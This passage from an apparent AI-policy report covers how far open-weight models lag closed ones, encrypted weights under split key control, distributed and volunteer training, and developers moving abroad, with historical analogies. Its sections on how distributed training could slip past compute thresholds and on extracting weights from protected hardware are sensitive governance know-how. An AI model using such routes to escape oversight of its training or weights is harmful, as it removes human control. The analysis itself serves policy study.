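| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, separate short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |

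Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91%, about the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. An easy test hides the gap because both models score near the maximum, and a public test may hide it if the training data included its questions. Developers' claims about their own models deserve caution for the same reason. DeepSeek put V4's lag at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), while CAISI measured eight months.

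It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months in cyber capabilities through most of 2025, and its newer figure is clearly lower, at 4 to 7 months. But Epoch AI's estimate of the general average lag rose slightly, from three months to four.

All these estimates compare open-weight models with earlier closed ones, and they may not hold for the latest advances. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both closed models from April 2026, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has recorded. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match those jumps on the same schedule. K3 had not matched them by July.

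If the lag stays between four and eight months, a government that restricts a closed model delays wide access to its abilities by about that long. Software defenders can use the closed model during that time to find and repair flaws, but the delay is much less useful against a new pathogen.

### What else a holder needs

Someone who has the weights of a large model still needs chips with enough memory to run it. K3 consists largely of 896 "experts", or sections of the model, and uses only 16 of them for each fragment of text, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the next fragment may use different experts. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 20 of them to hold the weights, and perhaps 24 to leave working space. NVIDIA lists its newer Blackwell chips as the supported hardware for K3, so owners of H100s may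 have to do extra engineering to run it.

A small company could obtain twenty-four chips. The 758 H100s set as the threshold in the November remote access rule could run about 30 copies of K3 at once. Chip controls therefore do little to stop a foreign government from running a published model, but they do limit how many copies it can run. That limit matters for large-scale uses, such as watching a whole population or attacking thousands of networks at the same time.

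A less skilled or careful user would get a somewhat weaker model, but still a useful one. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics without the prompt that Z.ai recommends, scores were 5 to 10% lower. CAISI staff also reproduced some of Z.ai's published results to make sure they had set the model up correctly.

The most lasting limit on holders of model weights is the difficulty of improving the model. Sharma argues that countries using Chinese models depend more on the next release than on the weights they already have. A copy of K3 will never get worse, but rivals and defenders will move on to better models. Its holder can train it further for particular tasks or download other people's improved versions, but a much stronger model would probably require far more compute.

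Suppliers of chips and cloud services have influence too. In 2025, Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips. The government retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure, though the United States could not have taken the weights away.

### Holding the file without being able to use it

So far, anyone with the weights and enough chips has been able to run the model. But if a developer encrypts the weights before sending them abroad, the host has custody of the file, while whoever has the key controls its use. The same distinction between custody and control arose with the launch codes for Soviet missiles left outside Russia.

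But the chips need the decrypted weights to run the model, so someone has to send the key to a machine that the host could open up. A partial solution is hardware that decrypts the weights only for approved software, and it works as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a unique secret into each chip.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware calculates a short fingerprint of the software and signs it with that secret.
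3. A key server, which may be in another country, checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs.
4. If they match, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only that machine can read.
5. The machine decrypts the weights inside a protected area that its owner cannot inspect.

If the host removed a safety filter from the program, the fingerprint would change and the server would not send the key. But the server does not check how an approved program is used. A user could still ask the program for help with an attack, and the program's own filters would have to catch the request.

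Physical attack is the greater worry when the host is a government. Researchers have broken the protection on some server processors by attaching equipment to their memory circuits, and an intelligence agency with a seized data center would have more time and money than they did. It would need to succeed only once, because the extracted weights would then run anywhere without a key.

The developer also remains a single point of control as long as it alone runs the key server. To avoid this, it can split the key so that any two of three parties can restore it, using a method called secret sharing that Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is 42. The developer chooses a random number, say 15, and adds it to the key once, twice and three times:

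| Party | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's government | 42 + 1 × 15 | 57 |
| Host government | 42 + 2 × 15 | 72 |
| International body | 42 + 3 × 15 | 87 |

If the developer's government and the international body combine their shares, they find that the shares differ by 30 over two steps, or 15 per step. Subtracting 15 from 57 gives the key, 42. The host alone knows only that 72 is the key plus twice some unknown number. Real systems use far larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so a single share reveals nothing about the key.

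This is the two-of-three rule from the earlier table, with a 2.8% risk of misuse if each party has a 10% chance of favoring it. The parties can still restore the key if one share is lost, for instance if a missile destroys the host's data center. They would have to combine their shares inside protected hardware, because if they used an ordinary computer, whoever operates it could save the key and use it without asking the others again.

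Permission to run the model must also expire if the parties want to be able to stop it later. If the hardware required new approvals from two of the parties every day, the host could not keep the model running by itself. The developer's government could not stop it by itself either, since the host and the international body could renew the permission together. This arrangement would not cover an unencrypted copy that the developer kept in its home country.

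Parts of such a system already exist. Companies routinely encrypt stored files, and Nvidia has sold AI chips with a protected mode since the H100. Cloud companies offer these chips mainly to customers who want to hide their data from the cloud company. Split control already protects other valuable keys. For example, at least three of seven designated officers must take part before anyone can use the master key that secures the internet's domain name system.

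As far as is publicly known, combining these parts so that several governments jointly control a leading model is still only a proposal, as are AI chips that stop working unless several states renew their permission. If permission had to be renewed daily and a war or a damaged undersea cable cut the host off from the other two parties, its hospitals could within a day lose a model they relied on.

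## Training one model across distant sites

A developer can train one model at sites in several countries at once, which disperses the model before it is finished. If scattered groups of chips could train a model as well as one huge data center, governments would lose much of their ability to control AI through compute, because only large concentrations of chips are hard to hide. How close developers are to that point depends mainly on how much data the sites have to exchange.

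### Why training chips sit together

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. In each step, every group of chips processes its own batch of text and calculates how each weight should change. The groups then average their results and apply the same change, so they all begin the next step with identical weights. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that a delay anywhere in this process leaves the rest of the chips idle.

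A signal in optical fiber takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers, which is tolerable when a training step takes several seconds. Sending the data can take much longer. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives an example based on DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, and assumes about 235,000 training steps. At 32 bits per weight, each site would have to send 2.7 terabytes after every step and receive the same amount. At 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed, one exchange would take eight days and the whole run more than 5,000 years.

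### Exchanging updates less often

The sites do not have to exchange updates after every step, as Douillard, Feng and colleagues showed in *DiLoCo* (2023). Their method, whose name stands for "distributed low-communication", works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for H steps, where H is typically 500.
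3. Each site calculates how much every weight has changed since the round began.
4. The sites send in these changes and average them.
5. They add the average change to the weights they started from, along with some momentum from earlier rounds.
6. Every site copies the result and begins the next round.

If a weight starts a round at 2.0 and ends it at 2.1 at one site and 2.3 at another, the average change is 0.2, so the new shared value is 2.2 before any momentum is applied.

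Each exchange is as large as before, but there is only one for every H steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. Rounding the numbers to fewer bits reduces it further. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, the savings would be:

| Exchange of updates | Number of exchanges | Data each site sends | Time at 60 megabits per second | Time at 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 235,000 | 631,000 terabytes | 5,300 years | 32 years |
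| Every 500 steps | 470 | 1,260 terabytes | 11 years | 23 days |
| Every 500 steps, with 4 bits per weight | 470 | 158 terabytes | 16 months | 3 days |

These times cover communication only and assume, as Epoch AI does, that a site cannot send and receive at the same time. A home connection would still be too slow, but a good business connection would be fast enough.

Training this way loses some efficiency because the copies of the model diverge between exchanges. Douillard and colleagues measured the loss on a small model of 150 million weights, using perplexity, a score of how badly a model predicts text. Eight sites using DiLoCo reached 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 of ordinary training with the same compute and running time. Ordinary training that used the same compute for eight times as many steps reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps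 instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

The loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI calculates from experiments in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run on 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a run at one site.

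A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the weights in fragments while training continues, so data flows steadily between sites instead of in occasional bursts. Like the original, it makes every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement by having a central program merge updates from whichever sites are ready, while the others catch up later. In a simulation of frequent breakdowns among 1.2 million chips, eight separate groups kept 88% of their capacity doing useful work, compared with 58% for a single group that could reorganize itself around failures. In real training runs, models with up to nine billion weights performed about as well as conventionally trained ones.

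Decoupled DiLoCo changes who can stop a training run. In ordinary training, a shutdown at any one site halts the others until the operator reorganizes the work. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the others continue, and closing one of eight equal sites slows training by about an eighth. Google's engineers designed it to tolerate broken chips, but it would also keep a run going after a police raid on one site. DiLoCo and its successors also put a complete copy of the unfinished model at every site, and each copy needs protection from theft.

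### One company with several sites

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) urge policymakers to distinguish between two forms of distributed training. In the first, one company coordinates a training run across several data centers. In the second, which they call decentralized training, many participants contribute chips without central coordination.

Companies have turned to the first form mostly because they cannot get enough land and electricity in one place. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta with dedicated fiber so that they can train one model together. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the sites about 700 miles apart. Epoch AI estimates that the Atlanta site alone has 769,000 H100-equivalents and 636 megawatts of computing capacity. Microsoft's account describes what the network can do but does not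 name a model trained on both sites.

Other companies have already trained leading models this way. Kryś and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5, though neither company has disclosed how far apart the data centers were. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* adds that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighboring buildings, and that Nvidia tested a 340-billion-weight model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Published results for low-communication methods involve much smaller models. Google DeepMind (2026) used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-weight model across four American regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

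With enough fiber, a company may not need these methods. Epoch AI worked out a plan for a 10-gigawatt training run, about 100 times as large as the one that produced xAI's Grok 4. The run would use 23 sites in the eastern United States, linked by a 4,800-kilometer fiber network. Each training step would take about five seconds, and the sites could exchange full updates in under a quarter of a second, so the run would take at most 5% longer than at a single site. The network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough power, because a network adds engineering problems, points of failure and permit requirements.

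Low-communication methods would make a bigger difference across an ocean. Each link in Epoch AI's plan carries 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Exchanging updates every 500 steps would cut the bandwidth needed to about 6% of MAREA's capacity, if DiLoCo works for such large models, which nobody has yet shown.

An American company that trained one model in Virginia, Ireland and Malaysia would have to obey three sets of laws, but all three governments would know whom to hold responsible, and the US government could order the company to end the whole run. The largest known projects have so far stayed within one country, with the two Fairwater sites and Google DeepMind's four regions all in the United States.

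### Networks of volunteers

A decentralized run has no such company. Participants lend their chips over the internet, sometimes for payment. The table lists four of the largest public runs. A standard estimate of the compute used in training is six operations times the number of weights times the number of tokens (fragments of training text). Epoch AI's figures imply that Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

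| Run | Weights | Tokens | Participants | Operations | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved only, up to 14 machines at a time | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 times as much |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved only | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 times as much |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Open to anyone, at least 70 in total | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,100 times as much |
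| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | Open to anyone, 330 machines | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 times as much |

The true distance from the frontier is probably larger, since leading developers have likely used more compute since Grok 4. Covenant-72B's developers described it as the largest decentralized run as of March 2026. That record may not have lasted, because BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported plans for a much larger model on the same network.

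In the run described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), up to 20 participants contributed to each round, and each was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Eight B200s cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, far more than a hobbyist's gaming computer. Twenty participants with the minimum equipment would have 160 B200s, which is less than half the amount at which the November remote access rule applies and about one two-thousandth of the compute at Fairwater Atlanta.

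Each participant trained alone for 30 steps and then sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, keeping the rest to add to later rounds. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position. This averages 0.22 bits per weight instead of 32, a 146-fold reduction. Exchanging changes only every 30 steps brought the total reduction in traffic to about 4,400-fold.

Lidin and colleagues report that a round took 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were working 94.5% of the time. The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the download limit they give, 500 megabits per second. At that speed, the updates from 19 other participants, about 2 gigabytes each, would take ten minutes to arrive. The connections were probably faster than the paper indicates, so the result may be weak evidence about training over ordinary home internet.

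Covenant-72B, which was trained across distant sites, answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6% in the same evaluation. Decentralized training can therefore produce a sound model, though this one was about three years behind the leaders.

Pluralis-8B is a better test of what ordinary people could contribute, since most of the 330 machines that trained it used consumer graphics chips. It was trained with Agora, a system that gives each participant only one section of the model, so no one ever holds all the weights (*Agora*, 2026). The participants hold the weights jointly, but none could stop the run by leaving, because machines joined and left throughout its 40 days and others took over their work. The run processed 63% as much text as a conventional cluster of H100s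 with the same theoretical computing power would have.

Whether such networks can catch up depends mostly on how many chips they can attract. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest decentralized runs has grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, while that of frontier runs has recently grown 5-fold per year. If both trends continued, the two would meet around mid-2031. Decentralized growth appears to have slowed recently. Covenant-72B used only 1.6 times as much compute as Consilience, though two runs are weak evidence of a trend.

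Epoch AI looked at other volunteer projects to estimate how far decentralized training networks could grow. At its peak, Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers for protein research, performed 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A hundred days at that rate would total 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, although chips that are good at simulating proteins may be worse at training. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

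### Would governments lose sight of training?

Kryś and colleagues worry first that a developer could avoid detection by dividing a large run among several cloud companies, none of which would see enough of it to raise an alarm. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, consider such fears overstated. They told Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that only about a dozen companies own enough compute for a frontier run, however many sites they spread it over. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already collect data on how much compute their customers use.

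The physical evidence supports Heim and Pilz's view of frontier runs. The smallest of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's plan would draw 300 megawatts, more than the Stargate site in Abilene had in December 2025. Buildings of that size are visible to satellites, and laying the fiber between them would be a large construction project.

Heim and Pilz's argument is much weaker for runs that are far below the frontier but still above a legal threshold. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a fiftieth of what Grok 4 used, so many more organizations can reach it than could train a leading model. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Rahman (2026) judges that developers could use distributed training to get around compute thresholds, at some added cost. The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because Heim and Pilz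 are discussing who can train the most capable models, and Rahman is discussing whether a fixed limit would hold. Which question matters more depends on whether the most dangerous abilities continue to require frontier-scale training or can soon be achieved with smaller runs.

Developers' shift toward reinforcement learning could also weaken the case for visibility. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Different machines can make these attempts separately, even with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they need to communicate much less. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way for INTELLECT-2, which improved an existing model of 32 billion weights. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer that the effects of this shift were highly uncertain.

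The second worry is that a fully decentralized network would be hard to shut down, because it would have no headquarters to receive an order and no single building to disconnect. Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that no training network was yet fully decentralized, and the one that trained Covenant-72B was not either. It relied on a validator, a program that chose which updates to accept, and on storage from Cloudflare, an American company. A US court could probably have interrupted the run through Cloudflare, at least until the participants found storage elsewhere, but an order issued after the developers published the weights would have come too late.

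The third is proliferation. For now, decentralized training adds little to it, because anyone who wants a capable model can download Kimi K3, which is far stronger than Covenant-72B. Kryś and colleagues expect decentralized training to matter more if companies stop publishing open-weight models. Volunteers could then continue to improve the last published versions, which suits scattered machines better than training a model from scratch.

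Kryś and colleagues also see benefits. A network of participants could train on private data, such as medical or vehicle records, without moving it across a border. Collectively owned models could also make people less dependent on a few companies, which would partly address the concern about a single holder.

### Oversight that does not depend on large sites

A company that splits a training run across ten sites has the same duties under EU law as one that uses a single site, because the EU's threshold counts all the operations in a run, wherever they take place. Violations are harder to detect when a run is split, however, because satellite images, electricity records and the proposed registration of chip clusters above a certain size all work less well as sites become smaller.

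Sales records and chip tracking work as well for a thousand chips spread across fifty buildings as for a thousand in one, because they count the chips themselves. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain useful because low-communication training changes where the chips can be but does not reduce the number a developer needs. They suggest that controls also cover memory speed and the networking equipment inside each machine, which still limit what a small site can do.

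The most useful measure for rented chips is to make cloud companies identify their customers and compare records, which would show how many chips one developer rents in total. The November remote access rule treats linked data centers as one, but it does not require unrelated providers to share their records. If the providers are in different countries, their governments would also have to allow the exchange.

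Rahman also recommends whistleblowing and forensic accounting. However widely a company scatters its machines, a large secret run requires payments for chips and electricity, and engineers who know what they are working on. These methods should work best against a company with a payroll and a bank account. They would be much less useful against a network like the one behind Pluralis-8B, whose participants already owned consumer chips that no export license or cloud contract covered.

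## Developers and engineers who move to another jurisdiction

A company that objects to a government's rules on training can move to a country whose rules it prefers instead of hiding its machines. A rule binds only where some authority can enforce it, so a developer may weigh obeying the rule against leaving.

Suppose a safety rule costs a developer $20 million a year, and moving abroad would cost $60 million once, plus $5 million a year in lost customers and staff. The move would save $15 million a year and take four years to pay for itself, so the developer would lose money if its new host adopted the same rule after three years. If the rule instead banned a product that earns the developer $500 million a year, the move would pay for itself in about six weeks. Developers are therefore much more likely to leave because of a ban than because of a duty to test models or report accidents.

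### What can move and what has to stay

The times in this table are rough guesses, but the differences between the rows are large.

| Asset | Time to move | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Code and model weights | Minutes to hours | Export law, where it applies |
| Legal headquarters | Weeks | Taxes, shareholders and sometimes the home government |
| Engineers | Weeks to months | Visas, families and willingness to go |
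| Chips | Months | Export licenses and a building with enough power |
| Large data centers | Cannot move; often years to replace | Power connections, permits and equipment |
| Customers | Stay where they are | Their own governments' rules |

A company that writes software and rents its computing could move to another country within a few months, but a developer of leading models would find it harder. If it moves its staff but keeps training in its old data centers, the government it wanted to leave can still shut them down. If it wants hundreds of megawatts of computing capacity in the new country, it may have to wait for someone to build the data centers, and American export law will probably still apply to the chips. It also remains subject to the rules of the countries where it sells. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the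 company is based.

### German arms firms after 1919

After the First World War, much of the German arms industry moved abroad to escape the Treaty of Versailles, which banned Germany from having tanks, submarines, military aircraft and poison gas. The submarine clause prohibited building or acquiring submarines "in Germany", so it did not rule out a design office in another country.

In 1922, three German shipbuilders, including Krupp's yard in Kiel, founded such an office in The Hague. The Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS) designed submarines for foreign navies, and the German navy secretly helped pay for it. A Dutch yard built two of its boats for Turkey, and yards in Finland and Spain built others. One of the Finnish boats, launched in 1933, was the prototype for Germany's own Type II submarine. Germany commissioned the first Type II on June 29, 1935, eleven days after an agreement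 with Britain allowed it to have submarines again. Building a submarine takes longer than that, so the work in Kiel must have begun while the ban was still in force.

Krupp let the Swedish arms maker Bofors use its patents in return for shares, and sent engineers to work on guns there. Another German company took control of Landsverk, a Swedish firm where a German engineer designed tanks. The aircraft maker Junkers assembled military planes near Malmö. Rheinmetall bought a factory in Solothurn, Switzerland, in 1929 and used it to develop automatic weapons.

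The work in Soviet Russia went further, because it included military training, and the treaty forbade Germany to send military missions abroad. Junkers opened an aircraft factory near Moscow, but it lost money and closed within a few years. From 1925 to 1933, the German army ran a flying school at Lipetsk, where more than a hundred pilots trained, many in fighters bought from the Dutch manufacturer Fokker. The army also had a tank school near Kazan and a site for testing poison gas.

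Allied inspectors had the right to enter factories in Germany, but not an office in The Hague or an airfield in Russia. Allied governments still learned a good deal. In December 1926, the Manchester Guardian reported on the Junkers factory and on Soviet shipments of shells to Germany. Philipp Scheidemann, a former chancellor, then attacked the secret arrangements in parliament, and the German government fell the next day. The Allies nevertheless withdrew their inspectors at the end of January 1927. By then Britain and France wanted better relations with Germany, so their unwillingness to act mattered more than any lack of information.

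None of the four host states was a party to the treaty, and each gained something. Dutch shipyards got orders, Swedish companies got patents and capital, and Swiss factories got weapons to export. The Soviet army got access to German methods and equipment when few other countries would deal with it. Because part of what the hosts received was technology, evading a rule aimed at one country also spread military skills to several others. The Soviet Union later based a class of submarines on an IvS design.

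The firms could not build a large army or navy abroad, but they kept design teams together, tested prototypes and trained instructors there. Mass production began only when Germany rearmed at home. The hosts' permission was also temporary. The Soviet schools closed in 1933, and Sweden restricted foreign ownership of arms companies in the mid-1930s, but by then Germany no longer needed the hosts.

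A ban on training large AI models might similarly drive design teams abroad, where they could keep up their skills on a modest number of chips while waiting for the ban to end. The German firms had their own government's help, which such teams might lack. A developer that left against its government's wishes would have to find money and protection elsewhere.

### A. Q. Khan

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, did have a government waiting for him. In 1972 he went to work for a Dutch engineering firm that served URENCO, which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had set up under a 1970 treaty to enrich uranium with centrifuges. These machines spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate out the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction.

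The treaty required all three governments to consent before URENCO's technology went to another country. Any one of them could therefore block a lawful transfer, but several sites held the designs, so protection against theft depended on the least secure site. In 1974, Khan spent about two weeks at the Dutch plant in Almelo helping to translate German centrifuge documents. A colleague, Frits Veerman, became suspicious of him. Khan's employer moved him away from centrifuge work in 1975, and that December he left for Pakistan with designs and knowledge of URENCO's suppliers. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

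Pakistan then bought parts and machines from European companies, often from the same suppliers, when export lists missed many components. Even with the designs, the suppliers and state money, Pakistan did not produce uranium suitable for weapons until about the early or mid-1980s.

From the late 1980s, Khan and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya. A workshop in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, a company in Dubai handled orders and shipping, and businessmen and engineers in Switzerland, Turkey and South Africa supplied other equipment. No single country's police saw the whole operation. The Malaysian company said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

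In October 2003, American and British intelligence had a ship carrying Malaysian-made parts to Libya diverted to Italy. Libya gave up its nuclear program that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. Pakistan pardoned him and never let foreign investigators question him. Libya had bought designs and many parts but never had a working enrichment plant.

### The feared flight of Soviet scientists

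When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Western governments worried that its weapons scientists would sell their skills to whoever could pay. State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a 2004 lecture by Deborah Yarsike Ball of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

In 1992, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began work in March 1994, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. A sister center opened in Ukraine. The Moscow center paid weapons scientists to do civilian research without leaving home. A later tally in the National Academies' *International Science and Technology Center* puts its spending since 1994 at more than $860 million, on about 2,760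 projects with 74,000 participants, or less than $12,000 per participant over the whole period.

The funding paid for only part of a scientist's time. In 1995, the US General Accounting Office judged that the center had made a good start. But it also warned, as the National Academies note, that most participants still worked at weapons institutes and might be spending the rest of their time on weapons research.

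In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty institutes across Russia to find out whether the grants worked. Half had received Western grants, 12% had applied without success and 38% had never applied. About one in five said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, including 12% of those with Western grants and 25% of the rest.

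The two groups' figures, 12% and 25%, average 18.5%, but the Wilson Center gives 21% for the whole sample, so the percentages probably use different weights or leave out different people. The gap between the groups is still too wide to be luck. With about 300 people in each, the true difference would be between roughly 7 and 19 percentage points if the sample were random.

The donors did not award the grants by lottery, so it is harder to say whether the grants caused the difference. The scientists who won them may have been more capable, or had better prospects in Russia, and would have stayed anyway. Ball and Gerber partly address this in a conference paper with the same title as the lecture, which reports that Russian grants did not reduce willingness to go. If ability or good prospects explained the result, winners of Russian grants should also have been less willing to go. But scientists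 with friends in the West may have been both more likely to win a Western grant and less interested in North Korea, and the comparison does not rule that out.

Older scientists were less willing to go. This matches another paper from the same survey, *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, which found that younger scientists felt less bound by duties to society. Scientists with experience of weapons research were as willing to go as others. However, the Ministry of Atomic Energy refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey missed many of the people who knew most about nuclear weapons.

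Saying that one would consider a job is also very different from taking it. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, writes that the mass exodus to hostile states never happened, although many Soviet scientists emigrated to the West. *International scientific migrations* estimates that about 400 Russian scientists emigrated permanently in 1992 and 426 in 1993, with perhaps four times as many leaving on contracts. Emigrants were only about 5% of the specialists who left Russian science. Most of the others stayed in the country and changed jobs. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, writes that tens of thousands left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen, and that few weapons scientists had sold their secrets.

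*Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (Alessi and Lehman, 1998) credits the Moscow center with keeping thousands of weapons scientists at home. Carrigan argues that they stayed because hardly anyone tried to hire them. She says successful nuclear programs almost never recruit foreigners for important work, and instead send their own scientists abroad to train and then bring them home. South Africa sent Waldo Stumpf, later head of its Atomic Energy Board, to a German reactor program, and five of its laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Khan, who studied and worked in Europe before returning to Pakistan, also fits this pattern.

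Both explanations may be partly true, since a grant removes a reason to leave and a lack of offers removes the opportunity. But if Carrigan is right, governments were watching the wrong people. Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites by 2003, while Western money was paying its own scientists to stay.

### Why skills travel badly without a team

States may prefer their own people partly because a single foreign expert brings less than expected. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, distinguish knowledge that people can write down from tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice and cannot fully put into words. They argue that nuclear weapons design depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, later generations would have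 to partly reinvent the bomb.

According to an article in The Independent, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing an atomic bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

Carrigan gives a smaller example from Iran, which had plenty of information about centrifuges. Many of its machines broke apart, and the engineers didn't know why. They eventually discovered that technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands instead of fabric gloves, leaving traces of sweat that unbalanced rotors spinning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. The Iranians found this out for themselves, but they lost a number of centrifuges and probably weeks of work.

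Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed veterans of the Soviet and American biological weapons programs and found that even an established program can lose skills when it moves. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) reviews her evidence. Both countries suffered long delays, repeated failures and extra costs when they transferred work between sites within their own borders. The Japanese terrorist group Aum Shinrikyo had similar trouble when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that people can pass on some tacit knowledge only after working together for a long time. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), she writes that secrecy makes this worse because people in a covert program cannot freely share what they know.

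The German submarine designers moved as a team, had steady orders and could work with experienced shipyards, so they are only an apparent counterexample. Khan had less of this support, and Pakistan had to build the team around him. AI engineers who move together should therefore keep much more of their ability than if they took jobs in ten different countries.

AI skills may transfer more easily than weapons skills in one respect. Much of an AI engineer's work is already in code, which runs the same way everywhere, whereas a centrifuge's performance depends on the manual skill of whoever assembled it. Finished weights are even easier to transfer, because people can use them without learning how the team made them. The hardest part to transfer is probably the judgment needed to keep a very large training run going, such as knowing which fault to fix first while thousands of chips sit idle.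 Engineers can practice this only on a large cluster, so a country that hires a few of them but has no such cluster may gain little.

### Manus leaves China

Manus is the best-known recent case of an AI company that changed jurisdiction. It makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research and coding with little supervision. The company began in China, moved to Singapore in 2025 and in late December agreed to a takeover by Meta for more than $2 billion. The move was easy because Manus had built its agent largely on other developers' models and had no big training site.

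China apparently did nothing about the move itself, but within ten days of the Meta deal it was reviewing whether the sale had broken Chinese law (The Straits Times, *Beijing's long arm hangs over Meta-Manus deal*). On April 27, 2026, after an investigation into possible violations of export control and technology transfer laws, China's National Development and Reform Commission ordered Meta and Manus to undo the deal (Small, 2026, *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*).

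Meta had maintained that the deal fully complied with the law, but it obeyed China's order to reverse it. From the beginning of June, it barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems (The Business Times, *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, 2026). On August 11, Manus announced that it would become an independent business again to comply with "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" and warned that some users might lose data (ChinaTechNews, *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

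China had no authority over Singapore's company register. It based its claim on where the technology came from, much as the US bases its claim over Taiwanese-made chips on the American technology in them. The order presumably worked because the people and companies involved still had something to lose in China. Founders may have relatives and property there, and Meta sells a lot of advertising to Chinese exporters. Such an order would be harder to enforce against a company with no remaining ties to its old country.

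The order also came late. Meta owned Manus for about five months before it cut off Manus staff's access to Meta's systems. China could make Meta give back the company, but that would not remove any knowledge Meta's engineers had gained from their Manus colleagues in that time.

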